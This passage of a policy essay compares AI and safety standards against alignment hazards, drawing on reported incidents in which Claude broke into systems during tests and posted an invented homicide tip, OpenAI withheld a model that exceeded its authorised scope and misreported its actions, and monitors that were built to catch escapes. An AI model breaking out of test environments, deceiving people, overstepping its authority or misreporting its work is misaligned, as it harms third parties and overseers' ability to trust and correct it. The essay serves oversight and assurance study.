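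The older professions still deserve credit for the habit of reporting. NIST's security catalogue requires staff to report suspected incidents internally within a set time. ISO's management-system standards require quality managers to correct a fault, find its cause and check whether "similar nonconformities exist". Anthropic did this on a very large scale after the summer's break-ins, though with machine-learning tools.

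Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed and that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Anthropic found no other cases as severe as the first four.

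An auditor who picked transcripts at random could hardly have done the same. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four incidents, the auditor would need to read a fraction f of all the transcripts, where

(1 − f)⁴ = 0.05, so f = 0.53

or about 250 million transcripts. Random sampling works well for missing signatures, which tend to be common, but very badly for rare and serious events. The outside evaluator helped in another way, since Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing for someone else to look.

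The wider search ended before Anthropic discovered the false tip. The company considers the tip much less severe than the break-ins, so a search for similar break-ins may have missed it. Counting the forms Claude sent to outside websites might have worked better. If Claude was only supposed to read pages and fill in examples, that count should have been zero, and an alarm could have gone off the same night. An accountant could also have compared Anthropic's log with records held elsewhere, including those of the police, who had the tip on record from the beginning. TÜV's auditors failed to make this kind of check at PIP.

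A functional-safety engineer would see the spam marking as a separate layer of protection that worked. But Anthropic had not designed it, and nobody knew how often it would stop a plausible lie. An engineer would not rely on such a layer without an estimate of its failure rate.

After the summer incidents, Anthropic also built an automatic monitor that can block an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the monitor looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly get internet access. A model that fills in a form on a page it has permission to visit does none of these things. By October the company had further tools, which blocked all the newly described cases when it tested them on those cases. An auditor would want to try cases that the designers had not seen. Bot Mutiny reports that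 Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation who is now at the AI oversight lab Transluce, told TechCrunch that the disclosure underlined the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

### Whether Claude was lying

Of these assessors, only a machine-learning evaluator would normally investigate why Claude wrote the tip. Anthropic believes that Claude had "only been producing example content" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view may change. The police objected to an AI presenting invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a homicide. Both descriptions could be correct, since Claude created a false impression but there's little sign that it wanted anyone to believe the tip.

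To help decide, researchers could build offline copies of the page, label some as demonstrations and leave the rest looking real. If Claude posed as a witness equally often on both, it might be treating every form as practice. Researchers could then reward the model whenever a website accepted its tip. If its stories became more convincing, that would be better evidence of deception. The answer affects the remedy, because clearer instructions might be enough for a model that confuses examples with reality, but not for one that has learned to deceive.

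None of the main standards requires this experiment. The EU code of practice comes closest, because companies that follow it have to assess loss of control and consider tendencies such as "lawlessness". For the assessment to count for much, someone else has to see good evidence. Suppose a company had run the British institute's 43 tests itself and sent the AI Office five of them at random, the minimum under the code. The chance that all five came from the 34 uneventful runs is

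34/43 × 33/42 × 32/41 × 31/40 × 30/39 = 0.29

so the office would have a 71 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad run. It would have far less chance of seeing something as rare as the false tip. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' evaluation results.

### A model that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The model could do more complex tasks with less help from people. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two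 evaluations. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), these tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done.

Both evaluations test roughly what an ordinary customer would want to know about an agent, but none of the main standards would clearly have required them. Under ISO/IEC 42001, OpenAI could decide what to test. NIST's framework is voluntary, and EN 18286 concerns high-risk systems. The EU code requires the company to assess loss of control, and these tests would be good evidence for that assessment, but the company chooses the exact tests.

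None of these documents sets a pass mark for alignment. Drafters have set pass marks for things they could count. IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures per hour, and China's guidance on generative AI requires at least 90 per cent of a model's answers to be acceptable. Under the EU code, a company sets its own limits. OpenAI therefore set its own "bar" and could have lowered it.

A standard could instead require that a new model do no worse than the old one, which avoids having to decide how much misbehaviour is acceptable. Suppose the old model exceeds its authority in 2 per cent of tasks and the new one in 4 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need to give each model about

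(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02² = 1,140 tasks

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and detection probability. A large AI company could easily run this many tasks. But the rule would let a company whose model behaves badly release another that is just as bad, and a model that recognised the tests could still pass.

OpenAI's decision is also evidence that employers don't always resist alignment tests, since the company gave up a planned product because of two of them. It may have had commercial reasons for caution, because its agents' break-in at Hugging Face had already drawn warnings from European officials. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, includes alignment testing for models that only its own staff use. Such testing would cover cases like Haiku's better than a test before public release.

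### Five concerns in the main documents

The table below compares how the main documents treat the five alignment concerns. "Named" means the document mentions the concern, perhaps in other words. "Assessed" means the document's users must assess the concern, and "test method" means the drafters also gave a way to check it. "Absent" means the document doesn't name the concern as a hazard, though its general precautions may still help.

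| Document | Reward hacking | Deception | Behaving differently when tested | Unauthorised action | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 (2023) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| NIST's AI framework and generative AI profile (2023–24) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Test method, for access limits | Absent |
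| ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety (2024) | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability (2024) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Test method, for handing over control |
| China's framework, first version (2024) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named, as acquiring resources | Named |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Absent | Named | Test method, in part | Named, as lawlessness | Assessed |
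| EN 18286, October 2025 draft | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| White House accord (2026) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named | Absent |

Researchers can already test for reward hacking by comparing a model's score with whether it did the task, and Anthropic included such tests in Haiku's system card. Experts from the committee behind ISO/IEC 42001 put the hazard in TR 5469, so its absence from ISO/IEC 42001 probably has more to do with the form that standard inherited from the quality and security professions than with the state of the science. NIST cited a lack of evidence, but that argument was weak for this hazard. Mandates better explain the gaps in SP 800-53, TS 8200 and China's framework, which respectively deal with protecting information, handing over control and national priorities. EN 18286 leaves specific hazards to a companion standard. The European code's drafters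 knew about reward hacking and may have considered it part of misalignment, which they included. The accord's drafters may have thought the same, since it mentions alignment in general.

OpenAI's decision shows that tests for unauthorised action are good enough for companies to act on. Few companies used AI agents when drafters finished ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework in 2023, so timing is a fair excuse for both. It is a weaker excuse for NIST's 2024 profile, but its drafters chose to leave out risks they considered speculative. TR 5469 and TS 8200 mainly concern automated equipment, where designers can usually list what a machine can do. The gap in EN 18286 comes mostly from its mandate, because the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start from an intended purpose and foreseeable misuse by people.

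Deception is only partly measurable. Anthropic argues that evaluators can look for acts such as altering records, hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript. These tests can catch a model deceiving people but can't prove that it never does. The state of the science explains the gap in the 2023 documents reasonably well, and NIST gave it as the reason in 2024. For SP 800-53, TR 5469 and TS 8200, the mandate is again the more likely cause, since a lie need not breach a network, injure anyone or prevent a person from taking over. China's cybersecurity committee knew about deception, having mentioned it in guidance seven months before its framework, but may have left it out for brevity or because the regulator had other priorities. EN 18286 leaves this hazard to its companion standard too.

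OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it was holding back a model that had done badly at reporting its own actions, and its president signed the accord the next day. At least one signatory therefore had a test for something very close to deception and trusted it enough to cancel a launch. Company heads and officials wrote the accord, so their interest in keeping their promises broad is a more likely reason for its omission of deception than a lack of tests. But they also wrote it quickly, and nobody has published the earlier drafts that might settle the question.

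Nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model behaves differently when tested, because a model that recognises the test can spoil the measurement. Researchers can suppress a model's internal signs of recognition, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they can't be sure they have found them all. This explains most of the gaps in that column, but drafters working after 2025 should still have mentioned the problem, because the European code requires companies to try to bring out hidden abilities and to explain how their tests differ from real use. The Commission's demand for reproducible tests may have discouraged the drafters of EN 18286 from going further, and the accord's signatories had little reason to invite doubts about their own tests.

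Loss of control also cannot be measured directly, because it involves people, models and organisations. Evaluators can test only parts of it, such as whether an agent accepts a shutdown. TS 8200 contains methods for checking that a person can take over a system, but they may not work on a system that resists. Drafters in Europe and China still named loss of control, after their governments had agreed to treat it as a problem. NIST was working mainly from Congress's list of qualities, and the EU put loss of control under its rules for general-purpose models, outside the scope of EN 18286. SC 42 covered control in TS 8200 but left it out of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard to which companies are certified. SP 800-53 leaves it out because its mandate is to protect information. TR 5469's drafters relied on conventional equipment to keep control, as their training had taught them. The accord's signatories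 promised to monitor alignment but made no promise about whether people could still switch a model off.
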